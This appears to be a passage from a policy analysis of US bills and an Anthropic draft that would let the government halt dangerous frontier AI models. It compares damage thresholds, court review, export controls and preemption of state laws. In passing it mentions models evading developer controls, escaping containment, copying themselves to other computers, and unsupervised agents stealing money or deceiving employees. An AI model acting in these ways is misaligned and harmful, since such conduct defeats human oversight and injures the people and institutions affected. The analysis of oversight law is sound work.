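The danger would have to come from one of three "enumerated" sources: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department could not issue the order and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue it. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk they found.

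#### Anthropic's case

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces and answers point by point. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and does not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other means of protecting the public. He also said it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

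Cimino also defended the court's role. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He cited urgent action on workplace safety and chemical risks as precedents. He said the draft also responds to the summer's incidents, since a court could halt a company's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

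The reference to California is accurate for the figures, but SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model. If the press accounts are complete, Anthropic kept the high threshold and shortened the list of harms. California also requires the damage to come from a single incident, so copying its threshold would bring the same difficulty with losses spread across many incidents.

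The comparison with workplace safety may even count against the threshold. Federal workplace safety law lets officials ask a court to act against an imminent danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, even to a single worker.

#### The objections

Mowshowitz argues that the threshold was always a compromise between companies, which wanted it high, and people worried about catastrophe, who wanted it low. Opponents of a low threshold could describe alarming cases that it might cover, but the Hugging Face attack is now a real case that a high threshold misses. He thinks any reasonable person would accept that a company should have to report such an attack, yet it "would not trigger anything" unless it caused $1 billion of damage or 50 deaths.

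This objection goes too far when applied to the reporting rules in Anthropic's draft, because on Cimino's account an escape into outside systems would be reportable. It is a better objection to the power to stop a model, though the government would have to prove a risk of damage above the threshold, not damage that has already happened. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives the example of a model that poses a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still falls below the threshold. Real forecasts are seldom so exact. If officials expect somewhere between $200 million and $3 billion in damage, with a 30 percent chance of more than $1 billion, they could argue that the risk of exceeding the threshold is foreseeable and serious. At the hearing, the developer's lawyers would focus on disputing the 30 percent estimate.

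Mowshowitz also objects to making the government ask a judge first. He argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down and argue about it later. A judge can act quickly, and Mowshowitz concedes that the workplace law allows a temporary order without notice to the employer. But the government would still have to assemble a case, and he points out that its only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator the company chose.

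Others object to the list of harms. Mother Jones correctly notes that it omits fraud. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, an AI agent's unsupervised theft of $1.5 billion from one exchange would be covered as theft. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to classify it as a cyberattack, which fits if the agent broke into the exchange's systems but probably not if it tricked an employee into sending the money. Mother Jones also says the government couldn't regulate a model likely to kill only a few people. That is too broad. The government couldn't block such a model, but the draft leaves liability in place.

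CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model covers a longer list of harms than the draft's, and the Secretary could use it for 45 days before a court examined the evidence.

### A planning threshold in a stop order

SB 53 requires plans and reports, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the law for having no emergency powers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a starting point for national rules, which then still meant publishing policies and reporting incidents.

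The exact figure matters little in a safety plan, but in a stop order it limits what the government may do. A company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars under such an order has a strong reason to dispute the damage forecast, and officials may have only days to defend it.

The word "imminent" tightens the limit further. Early in an incident, officials may know that agents have escaped but not what the agents will do next. Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of a mistaken order, but by the time a billion-dollar loss is clearly close, an order to the developer may come too late, particularly if the agents have copied themselves to other computers.

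There is a good argument for a high threshold if the order shuts down a whole model. Suppose a model earns $4 billion a year and the government suspends it for 45 days. The developer loses about $493 million in revenue:

$4 billion × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $493 million

Suppose the suspension is certain to prevent an attack that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of happening. The expected saving equals the lost revenue if the attack would cause about $986 million in damage. Revenue is only a rough measure of what the public loses from the suspension, but a threshold near $1 billion looks reasonable on these figures.

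Now suppose the government only disables one feature for some users, at a cost of $5 million. With the same 50 percent chance, the order is worthwhile if the attack would cause more than $10 million in damage. Both House bills allow such limited measures. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users or uses, and the Kill Switch Act lists slowing service and suspending accounts as options. But the FRONTIER Act requires the same billion-dollar risk for the smallest restriction as for a complete shutdown. The Kill Switch Act handles this problem better because it requires the response to be proportionate to the incident.

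Limited measures would also suit fraud. Shutting down a model with 100 million users because 10,000 of them are thieves would be hard to justify, but an order to suspend the thieves' accounts could be justified even if no single incident was a disaster.

| Proposal | Danger required | Who decides | Can the government act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Secretary of Commerce | Yes |
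| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damages, or an incident such as loss of control with no minimum damage | Department of Homeland Security | Only after a covered incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages, from a listed source | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes |

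#### The export-control order

The government had already interrupted access to Anthropic models without any of these bills. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two models stopped on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after it had stopped.

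Export controls depend on what a product can do and who may receive it, so officials don't have to forecast 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. This made the power quick to use but left the company with no published level of danger to stay below. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first, called its use in June "terrible" and ad hoc, and said it had permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

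The new bills might restrict this older power. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to use this procedure if they thought a model might cause $5 billion of damage in a single cyberattack, but if they were worried about $200 million of damage, or about foreign access in general, they could still use whatever other powers they had. An official who wanted to avoid the new procedure would therefore have a reason to understate the danger.

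According to press reports, Anthropic's draft would forbid any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, but Cimino says that it doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the draft has an exception that the press left out. The ban might also leave export controls largely untouched because it covers only other departments, and the Commerce Department administers most of those controls.

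#### The states' lawsuits

Eight states suing OpenAI are asking for much more than a 45-day suspension. According to Mowshowitz, they want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, and to forbid the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement (building better versions of themselves) until OpenAI can ensure that these will be "aligned with human values".

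Courts have no fixed damage threshold for an order of this kind. A judge ordinarily considers how likely and how serious the harm is, whether money could repair it later, and how much the order would burden the defendant and the public. The judge can also consider many small losses together, or a danger that nobody can estimate in dollars. The states would still need a valid legal claim, and a judge may be reluctant to decide when a model shares human values, which is far harder to measure than whether damage has reached a billion dollars.

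### What the states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the laws it has in mind. The act would still allow general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for the people and businesses that use AI, and laws that protect children.

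The ban on state disclosure rules extends only to catastrophic risk, so a narrow federal definition of that term leaves the states with more power. A state could still, for example, make developers publish their tests for scattered fraud. A broader definition would cover more harms but would also remove more of them from state control.

On incident reporting, by contrast, the bill would preempt state rules on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" regardless of how much damage the incidents caused. Suppose California wanted developers to report whenever unsupervised copies of a model stole more than $10 million from its residents. Federal law would not require a report if the thefts were small and separate and nobody had lost control of the model. But the developer could argue that California's rule concerned a security incident and was therefore invalid. If that argument succeeded,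 the developer would not have to report the thefts under either law. California could still ask banks to report AI-enabled fraud, since they are not the model's developers.

The ban on state rules doesn't mention stop orders or bans on release. New York could argue that its original ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would be allowed, because it didn't require disclosure, an audit or a report. The accompanying duties to publish and report would be much harder to defend.

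Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how strong the federal law is. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but said that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Supporters of preemption answer that developers shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* attributes this argument to technology groups and reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening the state laws.

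Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June, the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its critics mainly doubt that the draft is strong enough. Cimino says Anthropic plans to revise the draft to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

Preemption also makes mistakes in the definition harder to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that state legislatures can update their laws fairly easily, while changing a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the need. It therefore wants an agency to be able to change which models are covered and which incidents developers must report. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Officials could not change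 the $1 billion figure, the casualty figure or the single-incident rule.

### The November outline and the state of the bills

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third approach, the SAFE AI Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would provide for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

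The announcement gives no number of deaths or sum of money. If the bill keeps the announcement's wording, including the word "serious", as its test, officials could act against a danger to ten people, or against losses spread over many victims, without first showing that the losses total a billion dollars. But whether a model stays in use could then depend on how "serious" is interpreted.

Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. Mistakes in the federal definition would therefore do less harm. If Congress left out scattered fraud, for example, California or Utah could cover it.

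Beyer was still asking for comments on the text in November, so the proposal remained an outline. The other proposals had not advanced much further:

- LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, and a September copy of its record has nothing after the referral to two House committees on July 23. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought that a combined package could be eligible for a floor vote in December.
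- The Kill Switch Act is H.R. 9917 in the official record, which gives July 23 as the date of its introduction.
- Anthropic's text was still an early, private draft on November 5, according to Baker Botts.
- In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks by October, as The News International reported without giving its threshold.
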